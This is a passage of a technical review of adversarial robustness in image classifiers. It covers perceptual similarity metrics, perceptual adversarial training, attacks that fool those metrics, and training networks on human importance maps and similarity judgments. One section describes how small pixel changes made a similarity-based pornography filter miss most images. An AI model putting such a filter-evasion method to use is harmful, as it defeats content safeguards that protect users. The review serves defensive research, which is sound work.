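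Fitting the weights raised agreement with human judgments by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the outputs of real image-processing software. Most of the agreement therefore comes from what the classifier had already learned. When Zhang and colleagues used the judgments to adjust the whole classifier, agreement rose on the kinds of distortion used in training but fell on the outputs of real software, even though nobody had chosen those outputs to make the metric fail.

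### From a metric to a defence

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to defend a classifier against every change that people cannot see. They define the true perceptual distance $d^*(x, \tilde{x})$ as how different two images look to people, and $\epsilon^*$ as the threshold below which people cannot tell them apart. The ideal threat model for an image $x$ contains every $\tilde{x}$ with $d^*(x, \tilde{x}) \le \epsilon^*$. Since nobody can compute $d^*$, they replace it with a version of LPIPS:

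$$d(x, \tilde{x}) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

The function $\phi$ collects the scaled activations from all the layers into one list. This version leaves out the fitted weights, so it uses no human judgments of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues call the resulting set of images the neural perceptual threat model.

Their strongest attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), searches for an image that maximizes

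$$\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, \tilde{x}) - \epsilon\big)$$

The first term is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct label $y$. The second is a penalty that is zero within the limit and grows outside it. The attack varies $\lambda$ until it finds an image that fools the classifier without exceeding the limit. A second attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent, takes small steps and moves the image back into the allowed region whenever it leaves.

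Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of LPA to alter the training images, and adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$ to reduce its loss on them:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{d(x,\tilde{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{ce}(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), y) \Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy loss. Either a separate AlexNet measures the distance or, in the "self-bounded" variant, the network being trained measures it with its own activations.

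Laidlaw and colleagues then tested ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, against five attacks that perceptual training had not used. Two limited the change in pixel values, one altered images through their JPEG encoding, one warped them slightly and one shifted their colours. A classifier with ordinary training labelled 89.1% of the images correctly without an attack, but at most 2.4% under any of the five. The table gives the same measurements for four defended classifiers and adds a test with LPA.

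| Training | No attack | Limit per pixel | Limit on total change | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, limit per pixel | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, limit on total change | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
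| Perceptual, distance from AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

The "all five" column counts only images that were still classified correctly under all five attacks. Perceptual training did not beat every specialized defence on the attack that defence was designed for, but its accuracy fell far less when the attack changed. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet variant also did better on the combined test than a network trained directly on the attacks (27.8% versus 21.4%), and it took about a quarter of the time to train.

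Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that attacks that are about equally visible have similar LPIPS distances, so one moderate limit covers them all. A pixel limit would have to be huge to do the same, because the pixel distances of these attacks vary widely.

The results in the last column are much less encouraging. Perceptual training generalized to unseen attacks, but it is meant to protect against every image within the LPIPS limit. For nearly all the test photographs, LPA still found an image within that limit that fooled the model.

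### How well the limit tracks visibility

To check whether LPIPS measures what people can see, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgments of 2,800 image pairs, each a photograph and an altered copy. People saw one image for a second, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the other image, and said whether the two were the same. Seven attacks, including the two perceptual ones, produced the altered copies at three strengths each.

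The share of "different" answers for an attack correlated strongly with its average LPIPS distance ($r = 0.94$). AlexNet tracked visibility best among the networks compared, and even an untrained network tracked it better than Euclidean pixel distance did.

The correlation is good evidence that LPIPS puts different kinds of attack on a common scale. It is weaker evidence about single images because it compares group averages. The attacks were also designed to fool a classifier. Two of them had to stay within an LPIPS limit, but none was designed to make the LPIPS distance itself wrong.

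### Fooling the metric

An attacker can also target the metric, because LPIPS is computed with a neural network. The defence therefore relies on one vulnerable network to determine which changes should not affect another network's output. In self-bounded training, the two are the same network.

If a metric puts two images that look alike far apart, training leaves out the change between them, and an attacker can use it. A metric can also put images that look different close together, and training then teaches the classifier to ignore a visible change, making it over-invariant.

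*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) measured how easily an attack can make a metric commit the first mistake. They took 12,227 cases from Zhang and colleagues' data in which all the viewers agreed on which of two distorted patches was closer to the original, and altered the closer patch until the metric ranked it as more distant. One attack could change each pixel value by up to about 4 steps out of 255, and another could change a single pixel by any amount. The last two columns include only cases that the metric had originally ranked as people did.

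| Metric | Agreement with people before the attack | Rankings reversed by small changes to many pixels | Rankings reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean pixel distance | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS, a network-based metric built to tolerate small distortions | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

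LPIPS agreed with people far more often than pixel distance did on ordinary distortions, but small changes reversed its rankings far more often than those of pixel distance. DISTS shows that a metric can agree closely with people without this weakness, at least against the first attack. Ghildyal and Liu inspected the changes themselves and judged them invisible, but did not ask new viewers.

The attacks also transferred between metrics. Images altered by both warping and pixel changes to fool LPIPS with AlexNet reversed 10% to 43% of the correct rankings produced by 18 other metrics. Switching to a metric that the attacker has never seen therefore gives only partial protection.

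Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, altered ImageNet-100 photographs to increase their LPIPS distance from the originals as much as possible while changing no pixel value by more than 0.05, which they describe as nearly imperceptible. Almost every photograph ended up more than 0.5 away from its original. Laidlaw and colleagues had used 0.5 as the limit for the neural perceptual threat model in their CIFAR-10 tests, so a limit of that size would exclude these changes, although people would hardly notice them.

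### Different pictures, similar scores

The opposite mistake matters most when software uses a metric to search for similar pictures. DreamSim measures higher-level similarity, such as the pose, shape and number of objects. It joins the outputs of three large networks and scores two images by the angle between their joined outputs. It was tuned on human choices between synthetic images in the NIGHTS dataset and agrees with 96.2% of those choices.

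Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used DreamSim and other metrics to filter pornographic images. The filter compares a new image with 1,500 labelled ones and copies the label of the most similar one. Croce and colleagues changed each pixel value in the pornographic images by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, to make the metric score them as similar to a handful of harmless pictures. The attack used the metric's network but not the 1,500 labelled images. With DreamSim, the share of pornographic images that the filter caught fell from 95.6% to 5.4%. To a person, the altered images look nothing like the harmless pictures.

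An attacker can also start from a plain grey image. Croce and colleagues changed one until an ordinary CLIP model rated it as very similar to a chosen photograph. The result looked like noise, much as metamers from the late layers of standard networks do.

LPIPS is partly protected here because it includes early layers as well as late ones. Feather and colleagues found that early-layer metamers look much like the original photograph, so an image at almost zero LPIPS distance from a photograph should also look like it. This protection weakens as the allowed distance grows, because the early layers no longer have to match closely.

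### Repairing the metric

The obvious repair is to train the metric adversarially. In R-LPIPS, Ghazanfari and colleagues kept AlexNet fixed and refitted the channel weights on attacked versions of the patches people had judged. The gain was modest. On distortions produced by networks, attacking one of the two patches reduced agreement with people from 83.5% to 70.0% for LPIPS, and from 83.0% to 75.2% for R-LPIPS.

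Ghazanfari and colleagues then used R-LPIPS to attack classifiers trained with perceptual adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, these classifiers had kept 2.1% and 9.8% accuracy under LPA with an LPIPS limit of 0.5. With an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5, accuracy fell to 0.0% and 0.2%. The two limits are on different scales, so this drop doesn't prove that the original limit had left out many invisible attacks. R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances to small pixel changes, so a limit of 0.5 may allow larger ones. The researchers print examples of changes they consider invisible, but they report no test with viewers.

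Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, replaced trial and error with a proof. They trained a network $f$ to imitate DreamSim, but built it so that its output can never move further than its input does, a property called 1-Lipschitz. With outputs scaled to length 1, the distance between two images is $d(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \langle f(x_1), f(x_2) \rangle$. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to $x_1$, then

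$$|d(x_1 + \delta, x_2) - d(x_1, x_2)| = |\langle f(x_1+\delta) - f(x_1),\, f(x_2)\rangle| \le \lVert f(x_1+\delta) - f(x_1) \rVert_2 \le \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

The first inequality holds because $f(x_2)$ has length 1, and the second because $f$ is 1-Lipschitz. So the metric can never change by more than the total size of the attacker's change.

This bound and the gap between two distances determine how large a change can be while the ranking is still guaranteed not to change. On NIGHTS, one version of LipSim agreed with 82.9% of human choices. Its agreement was guaranteed against any change of total size 36/255 for 66.4% of the choices, and against any change of total size 108/255 for 23.5%. These changes are small. A total of 36/255 can move one pixel value by 36 steps, but spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it moves each value by less than a tenth of a step.

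LipSim also resisted much larger changes in tests. Under an attack of total size 2.0, DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96.2% to 0.9%, while LipSim's fell only from 85.6% to 72.2%. The proof gives no useful guarantee at that size, because this kind of distance always lies between 0 and 2. The proof also doesn't show that the metric agrees with people, since a network that gave every image the same output would satisfy the bound and score all images as identical.

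Croce and colleagues obtained a better combination by adversarially training CLIP's image network and using its outputs as a metric, without fitting it to human similarity judgments. The table shows their own tests of four metrics. Guessing would get 50% of the NIGHTS choices right, but an attacker who looks for wrong answers can push a metric's score well below that.

| Metric | Agreement on NIGHTS, no attack | Up to 4 steps per pixel value | Total change up to 3.0 | Pornographic images caught, no attack | Pornographic images caught, under attack |
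|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 95.6% | 5.4% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 62.6% | 35.2% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 65.8% | 26.2% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 92.2% | 75.0% |

LipSim did worse here than in its own paper, which reports 61.8% for attacks of total size 3.0. The adversarially trained CLIP model agreed with people more often than the ordinary one even without an attack (90.6% against 87.2%), so in this case robustness did not reduce agreement. But it was less robust on the small distorted patches that Zhang and colleagues had collected, where its agreement fell from 74.0% to 19.0% when each pixel value could change by up to 4 steps, and to 6.0% under the limit on total change.

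### Ordinary distortions and chosen ones

A perceptual metric can fit human judgments of blur, noise and compression well and still be unreliable on images chosen to break it. Those judgments cover only a sample of distortions, while an attacker searches for the images where the metric and people disagree. DreamSim had the highest average agreement with people in the table, but almost none under attack.

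All three repairs define an attack by a limit on pixel changes, the measure that perceptual metrics were meant to replace. Although pixel distance misranks the striped shirt, the limit is still useful because a small enough pixel change is invisible, and a metric should give it a small distance. The repairs enforce this. They do not guarantee the right distance for a shift, a warp or a new colour, which changes the pixels a lot but leaves the picture looking almost the same. For those changes, the evidence for a metric is still its agreement with people on sampled images.

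How much this matters depends on what the metric is for. In training, an imperfect limit can still help, as long as it includes many harmless changes and few that alter what people see. The results against the five unseen attacks show that LPIPS was good enough for that. In a test of robustness, an error in the metric makes the score wrong, because a visible change within the limit counts as a failure of the classifier and an invisible change outside it isn't counted. People therefore need to look at the particular images to support a claim that an attack is invisible.

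*SCOOTER* (2025) does this for newer attacks that ignore pixel limits and instead recolour a picture or recreate it with a diffusion image generator. Earlier papers had called such attacks imperceptible. *SCOOTER* tested whether people's ratings of real and altered images differed by less than a small margin, and none of the six attacks passed. This doesn't prove that people can see the changes, but it leaves the earlier claims without support. The diffusion-based attacks generally did better than the colour-based ones.

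ACA, one of the diffusion-based attacks, produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. An accurate perceptual metric would place such an image far from the original, outside any limit on visible change, although people might still give both the same label. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude these cases from their threat model, along with visible stickers that fool a classifier.

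## Training models to use the image regions people use

Perceptual metrics compare whole images, so they don't show which parts of a photograph people need to name what is in it. A smudge over a monkey's face makes the monkey harder to recognize, while an equally strong smudge on the leaves behind it hardly matters. Researchers record this difference in an importance map, which scores each pixel by how much it helps people recognize the object. Some have trained networks to rely on the regions with high scores. If networks are vulnerable because they rely on regions people disregard, this training should make them harder to fool, or at least force an attacker to change something that matters to people.

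### Where people look and what they need to see

Eye trackers record where people look, but tracking enough viewers for a large image collection is expensive. The Salicon dataset uses mouse movements instead and covers about 10,000 photographs. Its viewers had no task, so its maps show what attracts attention, which may include regions that don't help people identify an object, such as a bright shop sign behind a dog.

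*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) introduced Clicktionary, a game for measuring which parts of an image people need to recognize an object. One player uncovers parts of a photograph, and another tries to name the object from those parts. The resulting maps of important regions were at best weakly related to maps of what attracts the eye. Pairing players was difficult, so the game produced maps for only a few hundred images.

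In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) replaced the second player with a network and called the new game ClickMe.

1. The player sees a photograph with its category written above it and paints over the parts that are most informative for recognizing it.
2. The painting leaves "bubbles" of 14 by 14 pixels. The network sees larger patches, of 21 by 21 pixels, in the same places and nothing else.
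3. The round ends when the network recognizes the object or after seven seconds. The player earns points for the time left.

1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. They mostly painted the faces of animals and the wheels, engines and cockpits of vehicles. ClickMe maps correlated strongly with Clicktionary maps of the same images. Players could have learned what helps the network rather than what helps people, but this doesn't seem to have distorted their maps much.

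Linsley and colleagues then showed 120 people only the most important pixels of each photograph and gave them about half a second to decide whether it contained an animal. When ClickMe maps determined which pixels were visible, people reached their best accuracy with 6% of the pixels, but with Salicon maps they needed the whole image.

The same researchers also gave ResNet-50 an attention module, which strengthens or weakens the network's activity at each location, and trained the module to match the maps. The network's error rate on test photographs fell from 53.9% to 49.3%, but the maps did not help a ResNet-50 without the module.

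### Adding the human map to the training loss

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs no special module. It uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to the image, $g(f_\theta, x) = \nabla_x f_\theta(x)$, as a map of each pixel's importance to the network. The gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. Attackers use a closely related gradient to decide which pixels to change, so training that moves the important regions should also change where attacks alter the image.

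Their method, harmonization, adds the difference between the network's map and the human map $\phi$ to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert \big(z(\mathcal{P}_i(g(f_\theta, x)))\big)^+ - \big(z(\mathcal{P}_i(\phi))\big)^+ \big\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}_{CCE}(f_\theta, x, y) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

$\mathcal{P}_1$ is the map at full size, and each later $\mathcal{P}_i$ is a blurred and shrunken copy of the one before. The first terms of the sum therefore compare fine detail, and the later ones compare broad regions. $z$ rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to 0, so only regions of above-average importance count. $\mathcal{L}_{CCE}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the last term discourages large weights. For photographs without a ClickMe map, Fel and colleagues leave out the comparison.

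The rescaling turns a map with the values 1, 1, 1 and 5 into 0, 0, 0 and 1.73, and it does the same to a map with the values 10, 10, 10 and 50. So the comparison controls where the gradient is large relative to the rest of the image, but not how steep it is overall. Resistance to attack depends heavily on steepness. If the correct label leads by 2 points and the gradient of that lead has length 4, a change of size 0.5 is roughly enough to remove the lead. If the gradient is ten times as steep, a change of roughly 0.05 is enough, although the importance map looks the same.

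Fel and colleagues measure agreement by computing the rank correlation between a network's map and the human map, then dividing it by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. A score of 100% means that the network's map correlates with the human map as strongly as the maps from the two halves correlate with each other.

Before harmonization, the best of 84 networks, DenseNet121, scored 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Agreement fell among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt classified 85.8% of ImageNet test images correctly but scored only 22%, the same as BagNet33, which classified 63% correctly. Only half of the networks scored higher than the average of all the ClickMe maps, a single fixed map that mostly marks the centre of the image.

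Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that the decline had continued. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was closest to people, capturing about half of the variance in the human maps. Agreement dropped sharply in more accurate networks, which made more use of backgrounds, watermarks and other context. Such context can predict ImageNet labels without being part of the object, so higher accuracy may partly reflect peculiarities of the dataset. Fel and colleagues consider this at least as likely as networks having found better ways than people to recognize objects.

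Harmonization raised the agreement of ViT-B16, a vision transformer, from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, later harmonized two newer designs and reported these results:

| Harmonized network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with ClickMe maps |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
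| ViT-B16 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, six versions | 75.4–75.9% | 71.1–74.5% |
| MaxViT Tiny, four versions | 78.1–78.6% | 45.3–59.0% |

Giving the human maps ten times as much weight raised MaxViT's agreement from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point. Many of the most accurate networks train on images from outside ImageNet, but none of these networks did, so it is unclear whether harmonization would also preserve accuracy above 85%.

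### How large an attack is and where it falls

The usual measures of robustness consider how large a change a network can withstand. Linsley and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that the location of the change matters too. If an attack has to distort the monkey's face, people are more likely to notice it or to be misled as well. They therefore measure two things:

- Perturbation tolerance is the average size of the smallest successful attack, measured as the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked images.
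- Adversarial alignment is the average rank correlation between the attack's changes and the ClickMe map of the same photograph.

They attacked 283 networks on 1,000 photographs, each from a different ImageNet category. For each photograph, they took three gradient steps within a size limit. They raised the limit if the network still answered correctly and lowered it if not, until they had narrowed down the smallest limit at which the attack worked.

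More accurate networks tolerated larger changes (rank correlation 0.70), but the attacks on them matched the human maps less well (−0.53). The most accurate network, a transformer called EVA, labelled 89.6% of images correctly and tolerated changes about as large as adversarially trained ResNet-50s did. Its adversarial alignment was −0.15, so the attacks tended to fall outside the regions that people use. MixNet-L, which is 79.0% accurate, had an alignment of 0.38. Transformers generally had higher tolerance but lower alignment than convolutional networks.

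Harmonized networks improved on both measures, and attacks on them matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network. A harmonized ResNet-50 had a lower tolerance than an adversarially trained one (14.69 versus 23.95) but was about 14% more accurate on clean images.

The method itself partly explains the gain in alignment. Harmonization trains the gradient to match ClickMe maps, the attack follows a closely related gradient, and the alignment score compares the attack with ClickMe maps. The result shows that the training generalizes to new photographs, but it is not independent evidence that the network's vision is more like people's. The gain in tolerance is more informative because the loss does not directly reward it.

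A three-step attack can miss smaller changes that a longer search would find, so the tolerance figures may be too high. Linsley and colleagues checked 100 networks with a slower and stronger attack. The two attacks ranked the networks similarly (0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment), but this doesn't show that the tolerance figures themselves were accurate. They also don't report robust accuracy for the harmonized networks, so it is hard to compare these networks with the best defences. Every network, including the harmonized ones, eventually failed on every photograph.

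*Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop poster by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, reports the same trade-off across networks. It found that adversarial training and harmonization both increase tolerance and alignment, but only harmonized networks keep their accuracy on clean images. The poster is more favourable to adversarial training than the 2023 paper, which described attacks on adversarially trained networks as changing the background at least as much as the object. Much of the same team did both studies, so the poster is not an independent replication. Importance maps are also only one way to measure similarity to human vision, and *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found only a weak overall correlation between average alignment and robustness.

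### Vision transformers, gaze and medical images

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained a transformer, ViT-B/16, on where people look rather than on which image regions they need. Knights adjusted only the self-attention weights, which determine how much each part of an image influences the others, to make the model's attention maps resemble human attention maps from the Salicon dataset. Knights also trained a control model on the same maps paired with the wrong photographs. The model trained on correctly paired maps matched human gaze better than both the control and the original ViT-B/16 on all five measures, although its attention remained much more spread out than people's.

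Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary photographs, on distorted ones and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs unlike those used in training. Knights presents this as a success because the new attention maps did not reduce accuracy. But more human-like attention also did not help the model cope with noise, fog or compression, and Knights did not test whether it helped against adversarial attacks.

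When Knights applied an equivalent procedure to a ResNet-50, its correlation with human gaze fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and its accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. He suggests that transformers are uniquely suited to this kind of training because they keep attention separate from the rest of what they have learned. But Fel and colleagues had already improved a ResNet-50's agreement with ClickMe maps without losing accuracy, so the procedure, rather than convolutional networks, may have caused the declines.

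*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared networks' attention with human gaze on chest X-rays and on photographs of birds and faces. It used gaze to measure agreement, not to train the networks. Mamba, a recent alternative to transformers, agreed well with gaze on the X-rays but not on the photographs, where one measure showed almost complete overlap and another almost no correlation.

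Two attention maps can overlap almost completely and still be uncorrelated. Suppose people divide their attention between four parts of an image in the proportions 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.24, while the model's proportions are 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24. The maps share 98% of their weight, but their correlation is zero. A high overlap score may therefore mean only that both maps are spread over most of the image. On X-rays, even close agreement helps only if the people looked at the informative part, and they do not always do so.

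### The same region, used differently

A network and a person can have similar importance maps while using different features of the same region. Both may rely on a monkey's face, for example, but the person may use the arrangement of the eyes and mouth while the network uses the texture of the fur. Results from adversarially trained ResNet-50s suggest that this happens. A network of this kind agreed best with human maps in the 2025 comparison, but in the masking experiments of Subramanian and colleagues, such a network relied on a range of spatial frequencies almost six times as wide as the human one, measured in octaves.

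Fel and colleagues distinguish *where* the important features are from *how* an observer uses them. To test how observers use them, they uncovered between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in 200 photographs and compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks. The harmonized ViT followed the human curve more closely than the ordinary one, without being trained to. But the curve shows how much of a region an observer needs, not which patterns in it the observer uses. Metamers would be a more direct test, because an image that a harmonized network represents the same way as a photograph of a monkey should also look like that monkey to people.

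It is also uncertain whether attacks on harmonized networks would mislead people. Linsley and colleagues infer that these attacks are more likely to do so because they change regions that people use, but report no test with viewers. People can see that a monkey's face is distorted and still be sure it is a monkey, in which case only the network is wrong.

*L-WISE* (2024) used adversarially trained networks to alter images so that people could name the correct category more easily, and applied the method to moths, skin lesions and tissue samples. Changes computed on a network can therefore have the intended effect on people.

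Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, instead tested networks on images they disagreed about. They used an image generator to make 1,008 controversial stimuli, each of which one robust network put in one category, such as lion, and another network put in a different one, such as race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories. Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks matches each choice. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

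A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the images. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. People therefore often see something different in an image that a robust network classifies with confidence, even when they agree with each other about what it shows.

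## Training models on human judgments of similarity and on brain recordings

Importance maps show which parts of a photograph people use, but not how people relate objects to each other. Most people would group a green lizard with a dog rather than with a leaf. Some researchers train networks on these judgments, so that the networks' representations group images as people do. Others train networks to match recordings of brain activity. Both approaches are relevant to premise 4, the claim that bringing models closer to people makes the models less vulnerable.

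### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. If the images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, someone who picks the dog has judged the canoe and the cart to be the most similar pair, perhaps because both are vehicles. With a different third image, the same person might pick the canoe or the cart instead. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* therefore defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people pick neither of them as the third image varies.

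Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects. These objects can form 1.06 billion triplets, but according to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, 1.46 million choices were enough to place the objects along 49 dimensions, such as how colourful or animal-related they are. These positions predicted people's choices on new triplets almost as well as the consistency of human answers allows. The dataset has since grown to 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, and the number of dimensions to 66.

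A network can do the same task. Let $S_{ab}$ be the similarity of its representations of images $a$ and $b$. The probability that it keeps $a$ and $b$ together, and so rejects the third image, is

$$p(\{a,b\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

where $i$, $j$ and $k$ are the three images. Suppose the similarity is 2 for the canoe and the cart, 1 for the dog and the cart, and 0 for the dog and the canoe. The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the network rejects the dog with a probability of 67%, the canoe with 24% and the cart with 9%. The training loss is $-\log p$ for the human choice. It is 0.41 if the person rejected the dog and 1.41 if the person rejected the canoe.

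*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger ImageNet classifiers were more accurate but did not consistently agree better with people on this task. Applying a simple transformation learned from human choices to a network's representations improved agreement substantially.

### Rearranging categories without disturbing neighbours

The transformation maps each representation $x$ to $Wx + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a fixed list of numbers. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, found that fitting it to human choices alone damages the representation, and only 12.2% of ImageNet validation images kept their nearest neighbour afterwards. Random THINGS triplets mostly contain unrelated objects, so they provide information about how people relate dogs to canoes but little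 about how they relate one breed of dog to another.

Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore designed a "gLocal" transformation, which minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\lVert W - cI \rVert_F^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}$ is the odd-one-out loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}$ compares each image's similarities to other images before and after the transformation, and grows when close neighbours change. The last term keeps $W$ close to $cI$, a uniform rescaling, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ is the average of $W$'s diagonal entries. With this transformation, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour. The table gives results for one CLIP model.

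| | Original | Fitted to human choices only | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human odd-one-out choices | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Average accuracy after learning from five examples per category | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Detecting images that don't belong to a category (100 is perfect) | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted the transformation to deliberately wrong choices, it either changed nothing or made performance much worse, so the gains seem to depend on the information in human judgments. Networks trained only on ImageNet benefited much less than CLIP models.

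A transformation of this kind cannot fix every adversarial weakness. Engstrom and colleagues showed that, in a standard network, a modest change to a photograph can give it almost the same representation as an unrelated photograph. Transforming the two representations will generally leave them almost equal, so fixing this weakness requires training the layers that produce them.

### AligNet: a teacher that imitates people

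AligNet does change those layers. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues introduced it in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. Training a large network directly on THINGS worked poorly because it overfitted the 1,854 images. AligNet instead uses the human choices to train a teacher model, which then labels many more triplets.

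1. Fit a transformation to the representations of SigLIP, a large model trained on images and text, so that its choices resemble people's. Its agreement with them rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the consistency of human answers sets a ceiling of about 67%.
2. Sort the ImageNet training photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representations.
3. Form 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
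4. Record the probability that the teacher gives to each of the three possible choices.
5. Train other vision models, the students, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving their weights far from where they started.

The teacher, unlike the earlier transformation, learns from estimates of how uncertain people are. Suppose 60% of people would reject the dog, 30% the canoe and 10% the cart. An ordinary "hard" label records only the dog, so training can always reduce the loss by making the network more certain of the dog. With the "soft" label of 60, 30 and 10, the loss is lowest when the network gives exactly those probabilities. After AligNet training, the students' uncertainty also correlated with how long people took to decide. For triplets of unrelated objects, the correlation was about 0.5, up from between −0.01 and 0.18 before training.

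Soft labels can also replace the single correct label in ordinary classification, as Peterson, Battleday and colleagues argued in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). In principle, this could make a model either easier or harder to attack. If the label gives 60% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", the cat's score should ideally exceed the dog's by only $\log 2$, or 0.69. A small lead is easier for an attacker to remove unless training also makes the scores less sensitive to changes in the pixels, and a soft label for a clean photograph doesn't specify how sensitive they should be.

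### Agreement at three levels

To test AligNet, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of human choices, called Levels, from 473 people. Its coarse-grained triplets contain images from three different categories, its fine-grained triplets contain three images from one category, and its class-boundary triplets contain two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model scored a point when it agreed with the majority. The table gives the range of scores for seven models. Guessing would score 33%.

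| Triplets | Models before AligNet | Models after AligNet | Human-to-human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine-grained | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class-boundary | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.2% |

The trained models scored above human reliability at the coarse-grained level but stayed below it at the fine-grained level. The human score compares one person with the majority of the other four, and a model can match the majority more often than individual people do, so scoring above human reliability does not make the models more human than people.

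The training changed which objects the models represent as similar. Before training, one ordinary vision transformer placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background. After training, it placed lizards near other animals.

This helped the models learn new tasks. When they had only one labelled example per category, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. They also did better on the BREEDS tests, in which a model might learn to recognize dogs from Dalmatians and Schnauzers and then be tested on poodles. But human judgments account for only part of the improvement. When learning from one example, students of a SigLIP teacher that had not been trained on the human choices gained almost as much as students of the human-fitted teacher, though the difference was statistically reliable.

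### Hard photographs are not attacks

Muttenthaler and colleagues report that AligNet also improves robustness. Their main evidence is ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify and people classify more accurately. AligNet raised accuracy on this set for every model in the main comparison, by up to 9.5 percentage points. They also tested on photographs with added noise or blur, artistic renditions such as sketches and sculptures, and newly collected or relabelled ImageNet test images. None of these tests used a worst-case attack computed against the model being tested. The images in ImageNet-A are called "natural adversarial" images, but they are the same for every model.

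The difference matters because a model can gain one kind of robustness while losing the other. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare AligNet's results with those from a survey of training methods for the same transformer design, ViT-B/16.

| Training | Ordinary ImageNet test | ImageNet-A | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
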